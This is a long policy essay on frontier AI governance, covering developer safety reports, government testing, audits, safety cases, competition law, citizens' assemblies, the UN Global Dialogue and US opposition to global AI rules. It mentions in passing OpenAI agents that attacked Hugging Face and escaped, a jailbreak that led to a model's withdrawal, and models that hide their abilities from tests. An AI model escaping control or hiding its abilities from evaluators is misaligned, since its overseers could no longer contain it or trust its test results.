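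The answers showed that firms selling to consumers often publish their safety information, while those selling to businesses tend to share it privately with customers. Openness about training data was inconsistent. Participants found the exercise useful for sorting out responsibilities inside their own organisations, and asked for annual updates and more structured answers. More structure would also help outsiders compare the 19 free-form reports. But companies write the reports themselves, so the framework can expose contradictions and omissions more easily than false statements. It could become much more useful if an outside auditor had to confirm a few of the answers each year.

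### Tests, audits and safety cases

Testing by AI safety institutes gives governments their own evidence. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US standards agency NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

Fable's history shows that testing isn't enough. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic test its safeguards. The government still shut the model down three days after release, based on a report from another company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for lacking a formal test or agreed threshold. The two sides had not settled in advance what kind of failure would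 justify a withdrawal. The US testing centre also belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls and later lifted them. If the tester were more independent of the department, companies would find its reports of faults more convincing, and the public would have more reason to trust a clean result.

Independent auditors examine the company as well as the model. They can check whether staff followed the company's security rules, whether the incident log is complete, and whether the model on sale is the one that passed the tests. In a case like Australia's, they could establish when the company first knew. The weakness is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. The US Congress responded by limiting such consulting and creating a public body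 to inspect auditors. AI auditing would need similar rules, and auditors would need protection if they reported bad news.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A developer might argue that a model can't give hackers serious help, either because it lacks the skill or because its safeguards work, and officials could challenge each step. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a safety case for Fable that listed which kinds of jailbreak would defeat the argument, they could have compared Amazon's report with that list.

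Safety cases can also become a formality. A British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that those who prepared its safety case had largely assumed it was already safe. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases for its models. These safety cases will build more public trust if someone outside the company has the job of trying to refute them.

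### Can competitors trust each other?

Several developers have made commitments that depend on how their rivals behave. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Its 2025 safety framework, however, allows it to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can defend such a clause as realistic, but if they all have one, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for the rest.

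Sharing safety information is easier than slowing down together. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

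By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would score low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is not the ideal author of a scale that would have benefited its own product, and the government has no reason to adopt it unless independent testers do the scoring. Amazon's role also shows why companies hesitate to share information. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops competing models, and its warning to the government led to a rival's best product being taken off the market. Companies would accept such warnings more easily if the developer had a short, fixed time to respond before officials acted, except in an emergency.

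Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree on restraint. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to train smaller models or delay launches could look like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk, because the FTC has treated public invitations to fix prices as illegal. An offer about safety is different, but a company can't be certain that a regulator would agree.

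Developers can still do a lot under competition law. They can each slow down independently, agree on test methods, exchange warnings about attacks and lobby together for regulation. They can also ask the US Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if the benefits reach consumers. A statute would be a safer way to limit the pace of development than any of these, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.

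## How could the public take part in decisions that cross borders?

Every rule on frontier AI depends on a judgement about how much risk people should bear and for what benefit. If a law slowed all developers equally, they would not need to trust each other, but somebody would still have to choose the speed. Officials and executives now make most of these choices. The people affected could have a larger say, but proposals for this often fail to distinguish three things.

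Consultation collects opinions that people already hold, for example through a survey or a public hearing. Deliberation gives people evidence and time to argue before they settle on a view. Decision power means their conclusion takes effect even if officials dislike it. A referendum gives voters this power without requiring them to study the question first. A citizens' assembly usually studies a question carefully but has no power to decide it.

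Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cites a British survey in which 72% of people wanted laws on AI in 2025, up from 62% in 2023. That figure is useful to ministers, but it doesn't help much with harder choices, such as whether to delay a model that could help both hackers and doctors. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, describe four ways in which governments deal with citizens: informing them, consulting them, involving them and creating policy with them. They find that most online tools for participation still use the less accountable ways.

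### From lottery to recommendation

A sponsor, usually a public authority, starts a citizens' assembly by setting a question, a budget and a timetable. The organisers then choose members by a two-stage lottery. For a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by age and sex. The assembly had 40 members, according to *Citizen's Assembly on AI* by the AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss university that organised it.

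Most people who receive such an invitation ignore it. In the second stage, the organisers select from those who accept so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, education and any other traits they measure. The group may still differ from the public in traits they don't measure. For example, if people who worry about AI are keener to attend, the assembly will be more worried than the public unless the organisers also ask about attitudes. The EPFL AI Center surveyed 734 residents beforehand, so it could at least compare the assembly's conclusions with residents' opinions. Paying members and covering childcare make it easier for busy or poorer people to accept.

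The members next hear from and question experts and campaigners who disagree with each other. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who stop confident speakers from taking over, and then draft proposals and vote on them. In Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They worked for over 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

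DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from a foundation that promotes these assemblies, treats acting on the results as a separate stage. Snohomish County can act on its residents' advice by itself, because they were advising it on its own use of AI. An assembly on testing frontier models would have to persuade a government that regulates a developer, and a global assembly would have to persuade many governments.

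### A hundred seats for the world

Suppose organisers choose the 100 members of a global assembly at random from the world's 8.3 billion people. On average, India, with about 1.48 billion people, would get 18 seats, China 17 and the United States 4. A country of five million would have about a 6% chance of getting any seats. Only around 20 countries have enough people to average at least one seat.

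This draw gives everyone the same chance of selection, but most countries would have no members in the assembly. The distribution of seats also wouldn't reflect who controls the technology. A US government that disliked the assembly's advice could point out that Americans held 4% of the seats.

Other rules help small countries, at a price:

| Rule | India | China | United States | Chance that a country of five million gets a seat |
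|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seats by population | 18 | 17 | 4 | 6% |
| 1,000 seats by population | 178 | 170 | 42 | 45% |
| 100 seats by square root of population | 5 | 5 | 2 | 24% |
| One seat per UN member state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Under the square-root rule, a person in the small country is about 17 times as likely to be chosen as a person in India. With one seat per state, they are about 295 times as likely. A larger assembly avoids this unfairness but costs more, and a thousand people can't hold one conversation. Holding smaller assemblies repeatedly also helps, and costs less. If a new assembly of 100 people met every year, the small country would have a 70% chance of at least one seat within twenty years, though decisions about AI may be needed sooner.

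Nationality may also be the wrong thing to balance. On AI, a farmer without internet access in Malawi may have more in common with a farmer in Laos than with a software engineer in Malawi's capital. Davies lists groups that global discussions tend to miss, including people who are not online, older people, indigenous communities and the workers who label data for AI companies. Organisers could divide the world by region, income and internet access before drawing names, or reserve seats for the people most exposed to AI. Whoever decided which groups qualify for reserved seats would have considerable influence over the result. Drawing by region and income looks like the better starting point, because the organisers can publish the formula before anyone knows whom it will favour.

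### Language, money and fear

A hundred people drawn in this way might speak several dozen languages. Automatic translation makes this easier to manage than it used to be. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, for example, used AI translation to help it accept contributions in all 24 of the Union's official languages (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, 2026). But AI works worst in languages with little training data, so it would be least helpful to many of the people whom earlier talks left out.

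Organisers can avoid language barriers by having each language group meet separately. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports on a forum in which representative samples of people from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa discussed AI agents. Participants from each country met separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. The organisers could compare what Nigerians and Turks thought, but Nigerians did not have to answer Turks' objections, and that kind of exchange is the main reason to hold a deliberation across borders.

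At a workshop organised by the British campaign group Connected by Data, some participants said that using the word "citizen" in the name of a public process could exclude immigrants and refugees. Others warned that technical vocabulary alienates communities, and that without incentives only people with interest, time and money would take part.

Incentives, interpreters, travel and facilitators are expensive. France's convention on climate policy in 2019 and 2020 cost more than €5 million for 150 people who lived in one country and spoke one language. Online meetings are cheaper but shut out people without a good connection, unless local organisations provide a room and equipment.

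Free speech is a harder problem, because money doesn't solve it. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes countries with roughly 40% of the world's population as not free. About 40 members of the assembly might therefore have reason to fear reprisals at home for criticising their government or its favoured companies. Secret ballots and unattributed records would give them some protection. But an authoritarian government could still block recruitment or replace the random sample with loyal supporters. Leaving out China on these grounds would exclude a sixth of humanity and one of the two leading AI powers. It would probably be better to include Chinese members and publish how organisers recruited them, so that readers could judge how freely they spoke.

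Some people at the Connected by Data workshop also distrusted the UN as a host. They mentioned reports that organisers had censored critical speeches at AI for Good, a summit run by a UN agency.

### Five designs for global deliberation

A single assembly of 100 people is only one possibility. In a 2024 report, Connected by Data and its partners set out five designs for global citizen deliberation on AI. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, later used the report to argue for a permanent place for citizens at the UN.

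- A citizens' review follows an official summit or scientific report and gives a public verdict on it. Some members might attend the summit itself as rapporteurs.
- An independent global assembly brings together a lottery-chosen group from around the world to deliberate on its own agenda.
- Distributed dialogues let many local groups discuss common questions with shared materials and combine their results.
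- A collective intelligence process uses online tools to gather statements from large numbers of people and find where they agree.
- Organisers of deliberations on other subjects, such as health or climate, add questions about AI.

The review is the quickest to organise, and Britain has already had a small version. During the Bletchley summit in 2023, the People's Panel on AI spent four days watching webcasts, attending nearby events and questioning experts, then made recommendations. The weakness of a review is that officials have already chosen the agenda. Distributed dialogues can reach people who would never travel to Geneva, but someone has to turn hundreds of local reports into a few conclusions and could easily leave out a minority's objection. Adding AI as a topic to other deliberations costs least, but probably gives members the least time to think about it.

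A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. It first took up climate and food, in an assembly linked to the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. The 100 people in that assembly made recommendations after more than 40 hours of learning about the subject. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the Global Citizens' Assembly would start deliberating on AI in early 2026. In May 2026, Davies was still asking the UN for commitments that would help the Global Citizens' Assembly's supporters raise money for an assembly on AI.

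The other group, described in Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*, wants to involve over 10,000 people from more than 100 countries through local assemblies and deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss a subject. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom support it. Its first experiment involved 70 students. According to Democracy Without Borders, the full cycle was due in 2025 and 2026, but in May 2026 Davies still described the global deliberation as a plan.

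### The citizens' track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI proposal, published in July 2026, would connect many local discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Its central idea is the "docking point", a fixed place in an official process where decision-makers have to hear and consider what the public has concluded. Citizens might help set the agenda, speak in the main sessions, and later be told what their contributions changed. Davies also asked for affected communities to help check whether governments keep their commitments, and for the UN's Scientific Panel to address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes.

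The organisers launched the track on July 7, the second day of the first Global Dialogue, at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Connected by Data, 2026). The next day, after the Dialogue had finished, they held a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters on how the public might take part. It was part of a wider event for 180 professionals: 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026).

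The Dialogue did not adopt the idea. According to the UN Innovation Network, the co-chairs observed four areas of convergence. None was about deliberation by citizens, but one was the need for stronger international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement", which means involving companies, academics and civil society groups as well as states. Critics at the Connected by Data workshop feared that multistakeholder processes mainly help those with money and specialised knowledge.

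Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute said the forum had "left industry and citizens outside the room". The complaint about industry is hard to reconcile with CADE's count of more than 1,000 participating organisations, including some companies. The complaint about citizens is fair, because a campaign group can speak for people who share its aims but can't show what a cross-section of the public would think after hearing the other side.

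On July 31, Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget, but the organisers still hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. By September, Connected by Data was the interim secretariat, and the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for these assemblies. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions, recommends ways to make future Dialogues more inclusive.

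On October 16, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea became co-chairs of the New York session in May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They could, at little cost, reserve time for citizens' findings and promise a written reply, but producing those findings would be expensive for the organisers. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. If the money doesn't arrive, the organisers may have to settle for the short conversations, and the UN would receive something much closer to a consultation.

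### The case for staying local

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think that a global one is a poor use of money. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that no global public authority has the power to enforce an assembly's recommendations, and that global assemblies produce recommendations too broad to use. The declaration from an earlier global assembly on climate included seven one-sentence statements, one of which was that all governments and people must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz found it hard to identify any concrete effect of that assembly beyond the participants' own experience.

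Verhulst and Chwalisz call their alternative "AI localism". Residents understand how a system would work in their own schools and hospitals, and values differ between places. Residents can also watch officials act on their advice, which builds trust. Repeated discussion gives officials informed advice on trade-offs and can earn a system what Verhulst and Chwalisz call a social licence, the informal consent of a community. A database kept by GovLab, the research group that Verhulst co-founded, lists 153 examples of local AI governance.

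Patel and Wilson take the opposite view to Verhulst and Chwalisz, though they don't mention them. They argue that a handful of companies and governments shape AI globally, and that national rules mostly respond to harm after it has happened. A town that can decide whether its hospital uses a model still can't decide how a developer in another country tests the model, or whether the developer trains a more dangerous one next year.

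This reply is correct about frontier models, but it doesn't establish that a global assembly would do better, since the developer can ignore the assembly as easily as the town. An assembly's influence depends on whether the body it advises has authority over the decision, and the two sides are closer on this than they seem. Verhulst and Chwalisz include the EU in their "regional" level and want citizens' assemblies on its AI policy. The EU already imposes duties on frontier developers and can fine them. Davies, who campaigns for the global track, wants communities to take decisions at the lowest level that can handle them.

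They still disagree, mostly about where to spend scarce money. As long as the UN has no power over frontier developers, an extra assembly will usually achieve more by advising the EU, a national regulator or a city. This approach has a serious drawback for people in countries with little influence over any developer. An assembly in Nairobi could improve Kenya's own use of AI, but its members would still have no say over the models that reach them from California. That is the best argument for keeping a global channel open, and it favours cheap distributed dialogues over one expensive assembly.

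### What companies have done with public input

By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on ideas from deliberative democracy. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares these projects. Most of the early ones were closer to structured consultation than to assemblies.

In 2023, OpenAI paid for a trial led by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that runs online policy discussions. Participants voted on short statements about AI. In the global exercise, at least 70% agreed with 307 of the 389 statements (79%), according to vTaiwan's report. But when a group of young people wrote 51 statements on how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only two (4%) reached that level of agreement. Different people voted on the two sets, but the subject probably explains much of the gap, since it is easier to agree on general priorities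 than on how to handle cultural differences. The first figure alone would therefore overstate how much the public agrees.

The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The public's version shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. A small test model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and was about as capable. The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's later models, as the company took one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, into the constitution for Claude 3. Participants cast about 38 votes each but couldn't reply to one another,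 so the project involved little deliberation.

In OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, just over 1,000 people in several countries compared possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. It was cautious, for example, about letting models write political material tailored to particular audiences. Because OpenAI both ran the project and wrote the rules, the project had a more direct effect than most, but OpenAI alone decided which disagreements would lead to changes.

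The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a recurring series unrelated to the UN's Global Dialogue. Each round collects answers from around 1,000 people, and Davies and Colom report that participants have come from more than 70 countries. The series can show how attitudes change as AI develops, which a single assembly can't. The results inform researchers and developers, but no authority has to act on them.

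Tessler and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested an AI mediator in 2024. People in small groups wrote down their views on a question of British public policy, though no public decision depended on the result. A language model drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the most promising one. Members criticised it and the model revised it. Over 5,000 people took part across the study. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 200 people chosen to reflect the British population.

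Such a mediator could help a dispersed global assembly because it could work with thousands of small groups at once. But members communicated through the machine instead of arguing face to face, and a polished statement can hide an important disagreement. It would also be awkward for an AI developer to supply the mediator for a debate about AI developers. Some tools go further and simulate what citizens would say. Barry and colleagues' collection includes a critique of these tools on the grounds that they replace participation with an algorithm's version of it.

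### What governments have done with it

Belgium held a national citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the EU in 2024. Sixty randomly chosen people met over three weekends between February and April and described what they wanted from European AI policy. The panel was well designed, but EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act, the most important law on the subject, in December 2023, so the panel could only advise on what came afterwards.

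The clearest effect on policy came from a project that the UK's Department for Education commissioned in 2025, in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about generative AI. Over six weeks, the project gathered the views of more than 1,000 students, including some with additional educational needs. The students stressed the importance of keeping their relationships with teachers, and Davies says the department changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. Davies is not a neutral source, because Connected by Data, where Davies works, was involved in the project. But the claim is plausible, because the department controlled the standards it asked about and was ready to change them.

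More national citizens' assemblies may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI policy and ethics among the 85 proposals in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It repeated the recommendation in June 2026, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Ireland has unusual experience with such assemblies. In its assembly on abortion, a small group of citizens deliberated and recommended changing the constitution, and voters nationwide approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

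### When the sponsor sets the question

Critics of these exercises focus mostly on who controls them. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in which Chwalisz, the organisation's founder, criticised how AI companies gather public input. She said that the companies set the agenda and often exclude the main issues, that the input is only advisory, and that the methods fall short of normal standards, for example when organisers meet people only online or screen out those who know nothing about AI. She also asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever amount to democratic oversight.

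The trials support the first complaint. Anthropic and OpenAI asked participants how a model should behave once it exists, but not whether to train it, how quickly to release its successor or who should profit from it. A company can therefore follow every recommendation about a chatbot's behavior without changing its most consequential decisions.

Public input of this kind is still worth having, since people who use a product deserve some influence over it. But it becomes publicity when the company presents it as consent to things that nobody discussed. Davies and Colom think industry money could pay for citizens' contributions to the UN Dialogue, but could also let companies co-opt them. As a safeguard, companies could pay into a common fund while an independent body chose the question, the witnesses and the facilitators. The sponsor could also promise to publish the whole result and respond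 to it, and do so before the lottery, when it can't yet know which recommendations will be convenient.

Governments have the same temptations. A minister can ask an assembly how schools should use AI without asking whether they should use it at all, or can convene one to postpone a difficult decision. Letting members add their own question would help, as would letting a previous group of citizens choose the subject.

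### Can lay people judge frontier AI?

Members of a citizens' assembly can understand a dispute over facial recognition in twenty-five hours, but that may not be enough time to judge whether a developer's tests can detect a model that hides its abilities. The forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility but are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because the work needs specialists and giving members enough information to do it could be dangerous.

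Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, an assembly could have decided which incidents a company must make public, how soon, and who should pay for the damage. These questions depend on fairness and tolerance of risk, on which an engineer's opinion deserves no extra weight. After the attack, an assembly could not usefully have traced how the agents escaped.

Many important questions mix the two kinds. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, September 2026) proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of developers and national governments, should set the speed of frontier development. Such an assembly would answer the objection that Anthropic's chief executive has no mandate to propose a pace for everyone. But the right pace depends on both how likely a disaster is and how much risk people will accept, and experts disagree widely about the likelihood.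 If an assembly decided to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, no regulator could say whether a given model met that standard.

Assembly members could instead choose between rules that a regulator can apply. They might decide, for instance, whether development should continue or stop when tests are inconclusive. They would then have to consider the uncertainty and decide who should bear it. This would not settle who enforces their decision, and no government is obliged to follow an assembly that is independent of every government.

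Legislators, like most of the public, usually aren't experts on AI, but they have staff and can return to a subject for years. A standing citizens' assembly could have similar advantages. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 call for a permanent one in the UK. Members could serve staggered terms of a year or two, so that the group kept its knowledge and could meet within days of an incident. But members who serve for a long time gradually become insiders and may stop thinking like the public they came from.

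Assembly members will also depend on whoever briefs them. Like the UN's Scientific Panel, they can't assess evidence that a developer withholds, however much time they have. They would need independent experts who have access to the developer's records and can explain them without revealing dangerous details.

### A duty to respond

Under most current arrangements, a sponsor can ignore the members' report. A binding duty to respond would leave the decision with the authority but legally require it to accept, amend or reject each recommendation by a deadline, give reasons, and report later on what it had done.

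President Emmanuel Macron promised the members of France's climate convention that their proposals would go forward unfiltered. The government later weakened or dropped many of them. The members could do nothing but complain, and they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

The German-speaking region of Belgium wrote citizens' participation into law in 2019. A council of citizens chosen by lottery picks subjects for further citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and explain any refusal. Letting citizens choose the subjects also solves part of the agenda-setting problem. Paris gives its permanent assembly still more influence by having members draft measures with elected legislators. Barry and colleagues credit this arrangement with more durable policies.

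Suppose EU law required the European Commission to respond to an assembly's recommendations by a deadline, and the assembly recommended that developers publish the results of failed safety tests. If the Commission refused because the results could help attackers, it would have to say so, and assembly members could then ask why it couldn't publish a summary. Members of the European Parliament could take up the argument. If the Commission missed the deadline, a court could order it to answer, but probably wouldn't overrule the answer. The assembly would still have no power to decide, but ignoring it would take more work and attract more attention.

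Officials can also come to treat a duty as routine. Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that the public grows more sceptical when authorities hold participation exercises mainly to meet legal requirements. It cites an OECD survey in which 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions reported high trust in government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. Part of this gap may exist because people who already trust the government are more likely to believe it listens. Even so, a standard letter of thanks is unlikely to persuade anyone that they have a say. Such a letter would be harder to send if the official who wrote it had to answer members' questions at a public hearing.

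A duty to respond at the UN would run into Verhulst and Chwalisz's objection, because the Global Dialogue can answer a recommendation but can't carry it out. The duty would be more useful if it fell on states. Governments at the New York session could each promise to reply to the citizens' findings and say what they would do within their own laws. The promise would not be legally binding, but it would give people in Nairobi a written answer from the governments that regulate frontier developers, which no existing procedure guarantees them.

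## How far does current US policy block these arrangements?

A written reply to citizens' findings on AI would matter most from the United States, because most frontier developers are there. The Trump administration is very unlikely to promise one at the UN, since it opposes global governance of AI in principle. This opposition is the best-known American obstacle, but there are three others. US chip policy gives China a reason to distrust American offers. The Constitution makes it hard for the country to join treaties and easy for it to drop other international agreements. No federal regulator has lasting legal power to carry out a promise about frontier models.

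### From Paris to Shenzhen

The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, 61 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement required little of its signatories. Its passage on safety, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, mostly commends the earlier summits and notes their voluntary commitments. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, TVC News reported. The United Kingdom objected for almost the opposite reason, that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

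The White House set out a fuller position that July in *America's AI Action Plan*. It complained that many international bodies had proposed burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But it told American officials to argue inside these bodies for rules that favour innovation, and did not tell them to leave.

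The US position hardened in September 2025. The United States opposed the UN's new Global Dialogue in the Security Council the day before its launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In January 2026, the administration announced it would leave 66 international organisations, including the climate panel that served as a model for the UN's AI panel.

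The United States did not force a vote when the General Assembly created the AI panel. But in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

At the New Delhi summit that month, Kratsios repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Yet the United States joined the summit's declaration. MeriTalk notes that the text stresses voluntary, industry-led measures, which suits the administration's position. The United States will evidently join a multilateral declaration if it is nonbinding.

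The administration has also built its own group, Pax Silica, which launched in December 2025 and brings together countries that supply chips, minerals, energy or money for AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain indispensable to its members' economic security. The group has 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and 35 economies signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at its June 2026 summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

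The statement, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. A country could sign it and still require safety tests. The speeches at the summit were blunter. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau as wanting to "dispel the myth" of global governance developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China proposed in 2025. Brussels Report says that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, has described its approach as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact.

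In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's framework. Sending it would go well beyond refusing to take part, because a refusal leaves other countries free to build an organisation, while this letter would penalise them for doing so.

At the UN in September 2026, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme". Shortly before, he had written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The day after Trump's UN remarks, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (reported by Borenstein and Peltz). He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

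Trump spoke again on November 19 at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen, but reports differ on what kind of AI regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on the White House press pool, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Only the first wording would clearly cover a strong American law. But in both versions he also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology, so even the second gives members of Congress little reason to expect him to sign such a law. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he announced no new measure.

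### The administration's case

American companies built most of today's frontier AI without a global regulator. Helberg wants governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity, and Landau credits private enterprise for the US lead. A mistaken global rule would also be harder to notice than a mistaken national one, because no country would be outside it to show what the others were missing.

This is a good argument against broad rules for all AI. It is less convincing against compulsory tests for a few of the largest models, which would not affect most start-ups or the hospitals that use start-ups' products. The administration has also intervened directly. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing a standard that the company had failed to meet. An investor would probably find a published rule easier to plan around. The administration could fairly answer that narrow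 rules tend to expand. For example, regulators could keep lowering a compute threshold until it covered many more models.

US suspicion of international bodies also has some basis. Climate negotiations have been slow, and the Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were drafting facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. Vance warned in Paris that established companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

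US absence from international AI bodies doesn't keep Chinese companies out of them. The vote on the Scientific Panel showed how little influence the United States has when it simply votes no. It has much more where it holds a veto, as in the Security Council, or could insist on a permanent seat. An international body for frontier AI could also be small, technical and outside the UN, with seats reserved for the states that have the most advanced developers. This would reduce the risk of capture by China, though not by large companies, and the body might still be too slow.

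Fear of censorship and surveillance has a real basis. Many governments would like AI models to avoid criticising them, and an agency that tracked every advanced chip would know a great deal about American companies and laboratories. Helberg has promised to resist the "extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

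A treaty poses less risk of censorship than the administration's speeches suggest. The Supreme Court made clear in 1957 that an agreement with a foreign country can't override the Constitution, so a treaty could not authorise the US government to censor lawful speech. Negotiators could also limit the agreement to dangers such as biological weapons and exclude models' political output. American companies that sell abroad must already obey foreign content laws, whether or not the US signs a treaty. The surveillance objection is harder to answer, because verifying compliance requires some form of inspection. Verification tools could limit what inspectors learn to whether the rules were followed, but these tools are still prototypes.

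The argument that matters most to reciprocal trust is about China. "We're leading now over China by a lot," Trump told the UN, and said he intended to keep it that way (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). If leading in AI gives a country a military advantage, slowing down for an agreement that China secretly breaks could be a disaster. States can't yet verify what a foreign data centre is computing, so the administration has a strong case against a large bargain now.

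The administration's argument doesn't justify rejecting such a bargain permanently. If the lead is as large as Trump says, American developers can test more carefully without losing it. If the lead is small, racing may not preserve it for long, and a limit on both sides could be safer. A lead also doesn't protect against an accident at home, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The argument is best read as a reason to develop verification quickly, and the Action Plan already recommends that officials explore ways for chips to confirm their location.

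### Where Washington does cooperate

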